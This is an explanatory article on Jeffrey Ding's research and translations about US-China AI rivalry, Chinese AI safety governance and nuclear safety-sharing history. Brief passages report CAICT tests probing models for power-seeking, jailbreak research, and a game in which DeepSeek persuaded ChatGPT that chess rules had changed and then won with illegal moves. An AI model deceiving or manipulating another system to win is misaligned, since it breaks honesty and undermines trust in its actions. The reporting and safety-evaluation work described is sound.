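# Jeffrey Ding on US-China dialogue and cooperation on AI risk

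## Who is Jeffrey Ding, and what does he say decoupling costs those who study Chinese AI?

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how the United States and China compete and cooperate over new technologies. Since 2018 he has also translated Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter ChinAI. Both his research and his translations bear on whether the two rival governments can work together to keep AI from doing serious harm, and on how well each understands what the other is doing.

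AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Official dialogue, which diplomats call Track I, takes place between governments. The United States and China held official talks on AI in 2024 and revived them in 2026. In unofficial dialogue, or Track II, scholars, former officials and company staff meet without speaking for their governments. Decoupling means deliberately cutting ties between the two countries in trade, technology, research and study. It includes both American limits on chip sales and suspended student exchanges. Ding has written much more about chips than about students.

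### The translator and his theory of diffusion

Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at the age of three and kept up his Chinese at weekend classes in an apartment basement. He tells the story in a McKinsey Global Institute interview, *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. In 2017, as a master's student at Oxford, he joined the new Centre for the Governance of AI, which was looking for interns, preferably ones who knew Chinese. His research there led him to Chinese texts that "not a lot of Western analysts had digested". One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by Tencent, one of the country's largest technology companies, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute. Ding translated chapters and emailed them to ten or so friends. The emails turned into the ChinAI newsletter,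 which had about 8,500 readers at the time of the interview, around its third anniversary, and reached its 360th issue in May 2026.

In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that the country that gained most from past industrial revolutions was the one that spread a new technology through its whole economy, whether or not it had invented it. He is writing about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have potential users in every industry. Their benefits arrive slowly because ordinary firms have to retrain people and rearrange work. Factory owners first used electric motors to replace the central steam engine, and saw large gains only after rebuilding their factories around machines with their own motors. In an April 2025 interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Inside China's AI Strategy*, Ding gives the example of chemistry before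 the First World War. Germany dominated the Nobel Prizes and Americans went there for their doctorates, yet the United States pulled ahead because it had a broad base of mechanical engineers. If AI follows this pattern, a short lead in building the best model matters little, because the rival soon has the invention too and both countries then face a long period of adoption.

AI may not follow the pattern. Ding conceded to the podcast's host that the speed at which people can share code is a huge difference from the age of power lines. But he cited research on the OECD's developed economies which found that new technologies now reach the leading firms of other countries sooner than they used to, yet take longer to spread from those firms to the rest of the economy. AI that speeds up its own development is a harder case. Ding (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, takes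 this up while attacking a paper in which the American AI company Anthropic presents the years to 2028 as decisive for the contest. He has heard since 2017 that human-level AI is two years off. His evidence on self-improvement is an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. A reader who admired the book objected in the comments that the essay barely considers very rapid progress, and that seems right to me as a criticism of the OpenAI example.

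 The Friday clean-ups are evidence about how firms adjust to AI, and hardly bear on how fast the models improve.

### What English-language readers miss

Ding's argument about knowledge starts from the fact that Chinese readers follow Western AI more closely than Western readers follow Chinese AI. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019), he wrote that big developments in the West, such as a DeepMind breakthrough or an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, appear in Chinese within a day or two, which he credits to a large and fiercely competitive Chinese technology press. Most top Chinese developers also read English, while few of their American counterparts read Chinese. Michael Chui, who interviewed Ding for McKinsey Global Institute, had seen Chinese versions of the institute's reports circulate on the social network Weibo before its own official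 translations were ready. Ding called the asymmetry "the whole bet behind the newsletter" and said there would be no use for him once it was gone. He thought the gap was closing a little, thanks to better news coverage and to translation work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the DigiChina project, though far less was translated from Chinese into English than from English into Chinese.

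Ding argues that, as a result, outsiders overrate Chinese AI. In 2018, headlines said China's technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley. Meanwhile, the Chinese investment writer Li Guofei, drawing on interviews with Tencent insiders, described customer data scattered among departments that treated it as private property, and "pitifully few" engineers working solely on better algorithms. Few people outside China read the essay. Outsiders overrated Chinese AI rather than underrating it partly because Beijing's 2017 national AI plan got worldwide attention, while Chinese complaints about the country's weaknesses mostly went untranslated. Ding has translated many such complaints, including one about production lines with defect rates of around 1 percent, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 percent in the best foreign factories.

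Ding (2023) later quantified this point in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to the Senate intelligence committee. He split the indicators of the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that measure a country's capacity to invent, such as the quality of its top three universities, and those that measure its capacity to spread inventions, such as links between universities and business.

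| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to invent | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Capacity to spread inventions | 47.2 | 26.9 |

On invention China looks like a near equal. On adoption it is far behind, and Ding calls the difference a "diffusion deficit".

His estimates of the models themselves have held up less well. In the same testimony, he repeated a judgement he had published with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months". In the 2025 podcast, he described an Alibaba model that had outperformed Meta's Llama on many benchmarks the previous summer. His warning against hype therefore fitted the period when he first gave it, but is a poor guide to Chinese models now. He still defends his separate claim about adoption, and in 2026 he put cloud computing use among Chinese businesses at half the American rate.

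Ding also objects to treating China as a single actor that takes orders from Beijing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, his 2018 report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, rejected that picture and the idea that China was winning an AI arms race. He told McKinsey in an interview that local and provincial governments account for more than half of China's public spending on science and technology. The inland city of Hefei built a cluster of speech-recognition companies around a local firm, iFlytek, and a local university. Hangzhou worked with Alibaba and offered start-ups cloud subsidies and tax credits for offices. The misconception has lasted, and in January 2026 Ding wagered in *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* that many self-described China watchers would give a wrong or incoherent answer if asked whether Chinese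 companies can resist the government.

One of Ding's own examples weakens this part of his argument. Two CAICT researchers looked at the Biden administration's list of critical technologies, found similar lists in other US agencies, and concluded that Washington had a coherent, whole-of-government strategy. Ding found this funny because the lists are haphazard, and the Energy and Defense departments each use a different one. But in his account, Chinese analysts are the well-informed side. These researchers could read the American documents and still made the same mistake that Americans make about China, so translation can only be part of the solution. Ding puts some of the blame on rivalry, since each side fears that the other is moving faster. Another likely cause is that people who have never worked with a foreign bureaucracy take its documents at face value, which more translation would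 not fix.

### What he says about decoupling, and what only follows

Ding has been explicit about the benefits of US-China ties since 2019, when he wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that "AI research has benefited greatly from China-US collaboration." The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* reproduces the passage. The outlet, not Ding, predicted that such collaboration might soon end. His main example is Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. It had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom had gone on to large Chinese technology companies, and was essential to Microsoft's own research. An analyst who sorts companies into American and Chinese ones will miss much of how the field grew.

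He makes a similar point about the technology in the 2026 essay, where he calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese AI system "fanciful at best". Perplexity, an American search company, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. He also names two drawbacks of American chip controls. They may speed up China's efforts to make its own high-end chips, and they may push supply chains out of the reach of any later controls. How much these drawbacks matter depends heavily on his theory of diffusion. If AI transforms national power within two years, they come too late to matter much. If it takes ten years or longer, they matter more and the benefits of the controls shrink. Anyone who rejects his timeline can reasonably reject this conclusion too.

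In the essay's only direct claim about safety, Ding writes that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, especially if checks built into the chips themselves turn out to be a useful way to govern AI. He allows that the controls might still be worthwhile and asks their supporters to acknowledge this drawback.

Ding has said very little about the study, travel and access to sources lost to decoupling, and he has not argued at length that it blinds Americans to Chinese AI. In *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from January 2026, he recommended a podcast interview with a co-director of the Hopkins-Nanjing Center on the value of studying in China. His only comment was that as an undergraduate he had listed the center's two-language, two-university model as his dream graduate programme. The link lists in his *ChinAI Newsletter* for late 2025 include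 articles on a reported Purdue University ban on graduate students from China, delayed grants for language study and falling foreign enrolment, but sharing them shows only that they interested him.

Ding finds material by going through accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, seeing what friends post, and asking what colleagues in China are debating in their group chats. Such contacts come more easily to people who have studied or worked there. People who work together also share tacit knowledge, the know-how they cannot fully write down. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, Ding said he suspected that this explained why Chinese labs had not copied an American training method that looked simple on paper. Americans who know Chinese labs only from their papers would presumably face the same limit.

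Others have documented the losses. The US-China Education Trust (USCET, 2026) reports that federal funding for China-focused study has fallen sharply, many long-standing exchange programmes have stopped, and new state rules restrict what universities may do with Chinese partners. Its working group also describes obstacles on the Chinese side, which it considers a deliberate way to impede politically sensitive research. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise finds causes in both countries, including American scholars' fear of stigma. Even if Washington reversed all its own restrictions, then, it might not restore the access that Beijing has withdrawn. BUILA's *US to face critical shortage of expertise on China* warns that without people on the ground, the United States will miss new technology and rely on outdated information.

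None of this measures how much worse Americans now understand Chinese AI in particular. Ding's own career is a partial counterexample, since it suggests that a skilled reader can learn a lot online from a distance. He built up ChinAI at Oxford and, for a time, in his parents' home in Iowa City.

### Whether machine translation closes the gap

If the problem is that Americans cannot read Chinese, translation software should solve much of it. Ding took up the subject in early 2024 in *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, a ChinAI issue about an op-ed from the *Financial Times*'s Chinese edition. The arguments come from the professional translator who wrote the op-ed, and her examples are translations from English into Chinese. In one, a research abstract reported "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. In academic English, the phrase means that the evidence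 is too weak to support the conclusion, but Google Translate and ChatGPT both produced Chinese that affirmed the evidence and merely added that it had limits. Ding himself mostly contributed a joke comparing ChinAI to noodle soup from a hole-in-the-wall shop. This is a weak defence of human translators, and it relies on the software of early 2024. Language models have improved considerably since then.

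He gave a better answer a year later on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He called machine translation one of the biggest improvements to his work and said he puts every text through Google Translate first. But translating and annotating take up only about half of his effort. The other half goes into finding something worth translating, which he called "really the hardest part". Volunteers who want to contribute to ChinAI also get stuck on finding texts. CSET has an early tool that automates some of the search, and Ding left open how well AI could learn to judge what is worth translating.

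The podcast also gives the example of a Chinese phrase that can mislead American readers even when it is correctly translated as "value alignment". Chinese authors sometimes use it as Western researchers do, to mean getting powerful AI to follow its designers' intentions, and sometimes to mean keeping a chatbot's output politically acceptable. To tell which is meant, a reader has to know which debate the author belongs to.

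How much of Ding's answer will last depends on which parts of the search remain hard for software. Software can already scan far more public articles than one professor can, and it may well learn to pick out the interesting ones. But it can't read a private group chat among Chinese researchers, or replace a colleague in Beijing who knows that an impressive white paper carries no weight with the ministry. As translation gets easier, more of the remaining disadvantage comes from lacking such personal contacts, which the cuts to study and exchange put at risk.

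## Does China take AI risk seriously, and should it be in international safety talks?

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and invited China. Liz Truss, the former prime minister, criticised her successor Rishi Sunak for the invitation. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy has to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. At the summit, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and both countries were among the 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories acknowledged that AI poses risks and promised to cooperate in identifying and reducing them, but they set no rules for companies.

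Ding was glad that China attended the U.K. AI Safety Summit. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quotes him calling China "one of the two major players in developing some of these frontier AI models". That reason holds even if nobody in Beijing cares about AI risk, because an agreement without one of the two main developers would leave a large part of the problem untouched. It was a slightly awkward reason in 2023, when Ding was also telling the Senate that Chinese language models were years behind. He told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes beat Baidu's Ernie Bot even on prompts written in Chinese, though he thought heavy investment could soon change that. The gap has since narrowed, so his reason for inviting China is stronger now.

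How much China's presence at the talks achieves is harder to determine, and depends on what Chinese officials and companies want from them. In his speech at Bletchley, Wu defended the open release of AI models and asserted every nation's right to develop AI, alluding to American limits on chip sales. Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, pointed to China's advanced work on surveillance, which is hard to reconcile with the values China endorses in international agreements. Ding's contribution to this question is eight years of translations of Chinese texts in which people in China discuss the dangers of AI among themselves.

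### What the translated documents can show

The earliest is a long essay on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* (2018) compares him to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who brought the subject to a wide audience. Zhao considers superintelligence a threat to human existence and sets out conditions for surviving it. People would need practically limitless energy, so they never had to compete with machines for it. Engineers would have to build a kind of bomb into each AI system to destroy it if it tried to rewrite its own programming. He also wants a new world politics modelled on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

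Ding published Zhao's essay partly to end the "fiction that there are no discussions of AI ethics happening in China". One good essay is enough to disprove that, but it is poor evidence for any broader claim. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the text, and he relied on a professor of political philosophy to assure him that Zhao was influential. The essay also doesn't show what a ministry or a company would do.

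Five years later, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding reported that he and his collaborators had looked at about twenty Chinese language models and found that roughly half came with a published section on ethics, governance or safety. Most of these sections dealt with bias, fairness and toxic content, concerns that Ding thought had largely spread from Western organisations. He also cited Zhou Zhihua, who leads one of China's top AI teams at Nanjing University and had written in a China Computer Federation publication that researchers should not even touch AI of human-like generality. Still, Ding judged that Chinese discussion of long-term safety was less robust and deep than in the West. The worries with clear Chinese roots were about privacy and about algorithms that control people's working lives. Ding thought an exposé of the delivery times that software imposed on couriers had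 been a turning point, one that foreigners almost never mention.

CAICT's safety benchmark is better evidence about institutions, because a government-affiliated body runs it and companies submit their models. CAICT works with the China AI Industry Alliance, which recruits the companies. The benchmark's first round, in April 2024, included questions on whether a model showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity". In *Abandoned?*, Ding checked in the summer of 2025 whether this benchmark and two others were still active. SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group, had last updated its safety test in January 2024, and the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had last updated theirs in December 2023. Only CAICT was still releasing regular results, which it did every quarter. But its tests seemed to have shrunk, and the results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency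 of models to make things up.

He withdrew that last criticism in March 2026. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding (2026) reports that he had missed detailed tests of coding models, which he found in a CAICT report from November 2025. CAICT had tested fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025, and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". The report also describes a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful answers rose by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke them. The 2026 programme adds tests of AI on smartphones and of how autonomously AI can write code. In May 2026 Ding offered readers the first-quarter results as one of several possible translations, but the next issue of ChinAI was about DeepSeek.

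CAICT, a state-linked institute, is doing more than issuing slogans, because it publishes bad results about China's best-known models. But it withholds the names behind most of its results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developer of a risky model repaired it or simply released it. It is also not always clear what kind of danger the testers have in mind. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6 percent of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 model touched on "sensitive categories", and labelled this a new content security risk. The sensitive material could be instructions for a weapon or remarks about the Communist Party. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, as Ding explained on the Future of Life Institute podcast, so anyone who counts official documents that mention it will overestimate how much Chinese officials worry about accidents or loss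 of control.

The most official of these texts is a report on AI safety governance that CAICT released in January 2026, which Ding covered in two issues of ChinAI. Its four authors are affiliated with CAICT, the industry alliance, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They warn that fast-improving models bring "unknown risks", including "value alignment lapses", and report that all fifteen models in a CAICT test hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. The quality of the evidence varies. One slide describes a game in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules of chess had changed and then won with illegal moves. The report calls the game Chinese chess, which Ding thinks is a mistake.

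Ding was impressed by how well the authors know foreign work. They cite a German study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and Stanford's annual AI Index. This shows that people close to two ministries follow the international debate, but not that the ministries act on it. One passage in the report goes against China's diplomatic line. Wu had defended open release at Bletchley, but the report warns that open-source software lowers the barrier to misuse, and gives the example of a hacking chatbot that anyone could install in under five minutes. Ding was less alarmed and pointed to an analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming.

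Between the two interviews, Ding's emphasis moved from differences to similarities. On the podcast in April 2025, he cited a study by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which compared Chinese companies' safety promises with those that developers had made at the international summits and found many parallels. Ding had noticed similar parallels in Chinese companies' reports, which often adapt the practices of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. He also saw similarities in law. Experts at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had drafted an AI law with provisions close to the European Union's, and by some accounts China's registry of algorithms drew on an initiative in New York state.

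This need not mean that he changed his mind. In 2023 he was mostly talking about how deeply researchers discuss human-level AI, and in 2025 about company promises and regulation, where borrowing is easier. Both times he said the subject needed much more research. Neither interview measures whether Chinese concern is growing.

### What Beijing has built since Bletchley

The official record since 2023 is a better test of whether China's attention to AI risk has grown. According to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*, leaders at China's most important political meeting of 2024 made AI safety oversight a national priority, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. That September, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, whose principles include giving development and security equal weight while prioritising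 innovation. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the second version, published in 2025, added AI self-awareness and the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons to the list of risks, and kill switches to the list of remedies.

China also acquired a body to represent it abroad. Just before the Paris summit of February 2025, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the national AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, which had formed a network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives the association's Chinese name, which puts development before safety and translates literally as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. The Carnegie Endowment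 (2025) considers the association a sign that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems without a treaty, and a new opportunity for foreigners who want to discuss catastrophic risks.

The people who set technical standards have more influence over what companies will eventually have to do. In 2026 the standards committee set up a group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, with vice-chairs from CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results. That would be a concrete subject for safety talks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the country's main AI conference for the first time.

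Company behaviour has lagged behind. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* counted seventeen Chinese companies that had endorsed domestic safety commitments by early 2025. But according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published that October, DeepSeek was missing from a later round, and none of the Chinese companies that signed international commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The Shanghai AI Lab did better than the Chinese companies, publishing a plan for managing frontier risks and the results of its own evaluations. It wrote the plan with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety and produces much of the English-language news about it, so some caution about the more positive reports is reasonable.

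In March 2026 Ding recommended an interview with Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law who heads an AI governance institute there. According to his summary, China's rules for frontier AI do not yet require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

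A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* had asked people involved in Chinese policymaking about these issues in September 2025. They said safety was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. The speaker said the biggest change since then was Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws in software by itself. Overall, the evidence supports the view that official attention has grown a great deal since Bletchley. It gives much less reason to believe that a Chinese company would delay a profitable model because of a frontier risk.

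### Anthropic's case for a commanding lead

Someone could accept all of this and still think that talks matter less than staying ahead, which is roughly Anthropic's position in "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership", the May 2026 paper that Ding attacked. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic argues that advanced chips are the critical bottleneck in AI and that democracies must defend their lead in computing power or risk letting authoritarian governments shape the AI era. The paper's two scenarios for 2028 are a commanding US lead and a race in which China has drawn level. Anthropic expects a government with a new military capability to field it in "weeks, not years", so even a brief Chinese lead could be dangerous. It also argues that a close race weakens the incentive to develop AI responsibly.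 The company wants tighter enforcement of chip controls, but it does not oppose engagement and says it hopes safety discussions with China will succeed.

The argument about incentives is the most relevant to safety talks, and Ding addresses it in a footnote. He is not convinced that a large American lead "necessarily produces safer outcomes". He quotes a paper by Armstrong and colleagues, who modelled a race between AI teams that know their own capabilities but not their rivals'. Adding teams made the outcome worse when capability was low and better when it was high. This result supports Ding less than it appears to, because it concerns the number of competitors, while Anthropic is writing about how far ahead the leader should be. Anthropic's intuition is also natural, since a developer with a rival close behind has less time for testing. Ding concludes only that researchers should examine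 the assumption more closely, which seems right but does not refute Anthropic.

Ding is more receptive to concerns about cyberattacks. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese lab had built Mythos, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system able to break into critical American infrastructure. Ding sees "some validity" in this, because Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities might oblige a lab to report what such a model finds. But he cites a study that found the rules ambiguous and the ministry in charge unlikely to cope with the volume of reports. On the podcast a year earlier, he had made a broader case against decisive cyberattacks, using the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The most important systems are not connected to outside networks, so the attackers needed someone on site to plug in a USB drive. They also needed a full replica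 of the centrifuge plant to practise on. Writing the software took less effort than these steps. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could disable a nuclear arsenal overnight, but it is less reassuring about hospitals, banks and other systems that are on a network.

Ding also rejects the argument that the world must choose between American leadership in AI and authoritarian rule. He has covered surveillance for years and shares the concern about it, but he thinks the argument repeats the mistake people made when they expected the internet to spread democracy. The internet did not free China, Russia or Iran, and he doubts that Chinese AI will spread dictatorship any more reliably.

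Much of the essay compares Anthropic to a church, quoting scripture on the folly of predicting the end times. The comparison is entertaining, and Ding's complaint that Anthropic ignores opposing evidence is fair, since the company has a commercial interest in the outcome. But he writes almost nothing about whether Chinese officials would keep a safety agreement, so a reader could agree with all seven of his objections and still doubt that talks would accomplish anything.

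### Whether rivalry swallows the shared problem

Bill Drexel, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised that doubt after Bletchley. He told Henshall that American diplomats try to set apart common concerns such as climate change, space debris and biological risks, but perceive that China "chronically subordinates" them to its contest with the United States. He also suspected that China might have other motives for participating. A week before the summit, Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists, had joined other academics in calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, so Drexel guessed that officials might have approved this one, perhaps because they were worried about the technology or hoped that safety discussions would give Chinese developers more time.

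The first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, fit Drexel's description. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), while the Chinese side sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. But the talks also fit Ding's warning that chip controls undermine cooperation. The United States had tightened those controls two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and Drexel himself described American policy as "something close to economic war". Chinese officials may well think the United States put rivalry first.

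Drexel also suggested that the controls might have the opposite of the effect Ding expects. If Chinese leaders decided they could not keep pace, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. There was no sign of this at the Geneva meeting, though one meeting is limited evidence.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, answered that rivals can cooperate on a common interest without first repairing their relationship. His example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on during the Cold War. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks hostility rules out agreement, but the treaty mainly restrained other countries. Both superpowers kept their arsenals and gained from having fewer nuclear neighbours, so neither had to trust the other much.

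The closest equivalent in AI would be a joint effort to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. An agreement to slow down or restrict the two countries' own best models would require more than the treaty did. Chinese companies have embraced open release, which would complicate even the joint effort because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it.

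Drexel's objection is a reason to expect little from talks and to watch for demands about chips. It is a weaker reason to exclude China, because exclusion would not make Chinese models safer. Trager favoured using summits alongside the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing, and doubted that export controls would be enough to govern AI.

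## What does nuclear history show about sharing safety methods with a rival?

Ding's historical research examines how one nuclear state can help a rival prevent accidental or unauthorised detonations of its weapons. This kind of cooperation is harder than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which placed few demands on the superpowers' own weapons. His main example is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States has an interest in other countries using such locks, because an unintended detonation could start a war that no government had chosen. In the early 1960s it told the Soviet Union, its most dangerous enemy, about PALs, but decades later it withheld them from China and Pakistan, which were much weaker.

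In *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Ding argues that a government may want to share a safety method with a rival and still be unable to. He compares seatbelts with automatic braking. A rival carmaker can copy a seatbelt from a description, but automatic braking depends on sensors and software tied into the rest of the car. To share it, the two companies' engineers would have to work side by side, and would learn a lot about each other's designs.

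PALs changed in much the same way. The early ones were simple locks, but later ones sit deep inside the warhead, so explaining how to install one reveals something about how the warhead works. The recipient also needs tacit knowledge, which no manual can supply. Ding concludes that rivals can share complex methods only if their scientists already trust each other. He writes that regular technical cooperation is "crucial to building the trust for scientists to transfer tacit knowledge".

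### Four cases

Ding tests this theory on four episodes, using archives and 20 interviews.

| Case | Methods at issue | Existing scientific ties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Weak | Shared as a concept |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | PALs withheld, basic equipment supplied |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Shared |

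In the Soviet case, the Americans only had to convey the idea of a lock, and Soviet engineers could work out the rest. According to Ding, this took very little trust. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, draws nearly the opposite lesson and credits the Soviet success to earlier US-Soviet engagement. If Ding is right, governments can share simple AI safety methods immediately.

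After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States gave it about $100 million of basic security equipment but no PALs. The case is useful to Ding because the same two governments shared simple technology and not complex technology. However, American officials would have had reasons to withhold PALs even if the transfer had been easy. RAND points out that American policymakers feared better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have raised the overall risk. Pakistan also counts as a non-nuclear state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping such states to make nuclear weapons.

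The United States shared complex methods in only one of the four cases, Russia. Ding traces the trust behind that sharing to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. By the 1990s, scientists at the two countries' weapons laboratories knew each other well enough to take on sensitive joint work, including a monitoring project called TOBOS.

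The Soviet Union collapsed between the 1988 experiment and the sharing of complex safety methods. Russia's weapons complex was then short of money, and the US government feared losing track of warheads, nuclear material and the people who knew how to use them. In April 2025, Kevin Wang asked Ding whether a tariff war would make trust hard to build. In Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding answers that the Cold War was an "existential struggle" and still left "opportunities for lower-level trust building exercises". The 1988 experiment supports his answer because it took place between rivals, but the complex methods were shared only after one of them had collapsed. The Russian case therefore shows that scientists can start building trust during a rivalry, but it leaves open whether governments will let them use that trust before the rivalry eases.

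### China and the problem of politics

In the China case, Ding counts nine trips by American scientists and reports that a glossary of technical terms was still under review in 1998. The contacts ended after the 1999 Cox report, in which a US House committee accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. Ding argues that the two sides never built enough trust for anything as sensitive as a PAL.

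Siegfried Hecker, who took part in the cooperation and directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, has now written a much fuller account. Ding interviewed him. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes relations between the scientists that were warmer, and started earlier, than Ding's "weak ties" suggests. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels, talked to the staff and took home rock samples for his old colleagues to analyse.

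Agnew also took home a request for help with PALs. Energy Department officials turned it down, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This looks like a weak excuse, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to stop new states from getting nuclear weapons, and China already counted as a nuclear state, having tested a bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The officials said no before anyone had found out whether the scientists could manage the transfer.

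Something similar happened in 1994, when Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, and found its scientists candid and keen to cooperate. He and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads relied on careful handling for their safety. The warheads apparently lacked a basic design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off at one point by accident. The Chinese expressed interest in working on weapons safety, and Hecker recommended it to Washington, but the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

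The programme held five major workshops in its first two years, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating ways to guard and account for nuclear material. But Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with the Chinese weapons scientists.

All this supports a competing explanation, that domestic politics kept the United States from sharing with China. Ding's best evidence against it is that the glossary was still unfinished before the Cox report appeared, so the report cannot be the whole reason for the lack of progress. But Hecker's history suggests that politics had slowed the work well before then, through the supervision of those six agencies. Ding's theory requires regular exchange with institutional support, and Washington withheld that support in China's case. The theory is right about what was missing in the 1990s, but it is less convincing as an alternative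 to the political explanation, because politics was a large part of why it was missing.

In late 2003 Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to propose that the American and Chinese weapons laboratories resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons research, wanted a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks got the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The laboratories never resumed their exchange, although the scientists on both sides wanted to.

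Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes survived, and Hecker credits it with large improvements. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped upgrade security at eleven facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker believes the benefits also reached the weapons complex, but he admits that after 1999 the Americans had no direct way to tell. Civilian cooperation has also declined since then. NTI (2026), an American nuclear security organisation, says strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject, and it helped host an unofficial meeting near Beijing in July 2026.

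### What four American cases cannot settle

The United States is the provider in all four of Ding's cases, so the apparent general rule about complex technology could partly reflect American law, secrecy and party politics. Only the Russian case combines complex methods with strong ties, and it differs from the others in several other ways. For example, Russia had been a nuclear peer, with 715 tests to America's 1,054, while China had carried out about 45. An exchange between equals is easier to defend at home than one in which the other side has more to learn.

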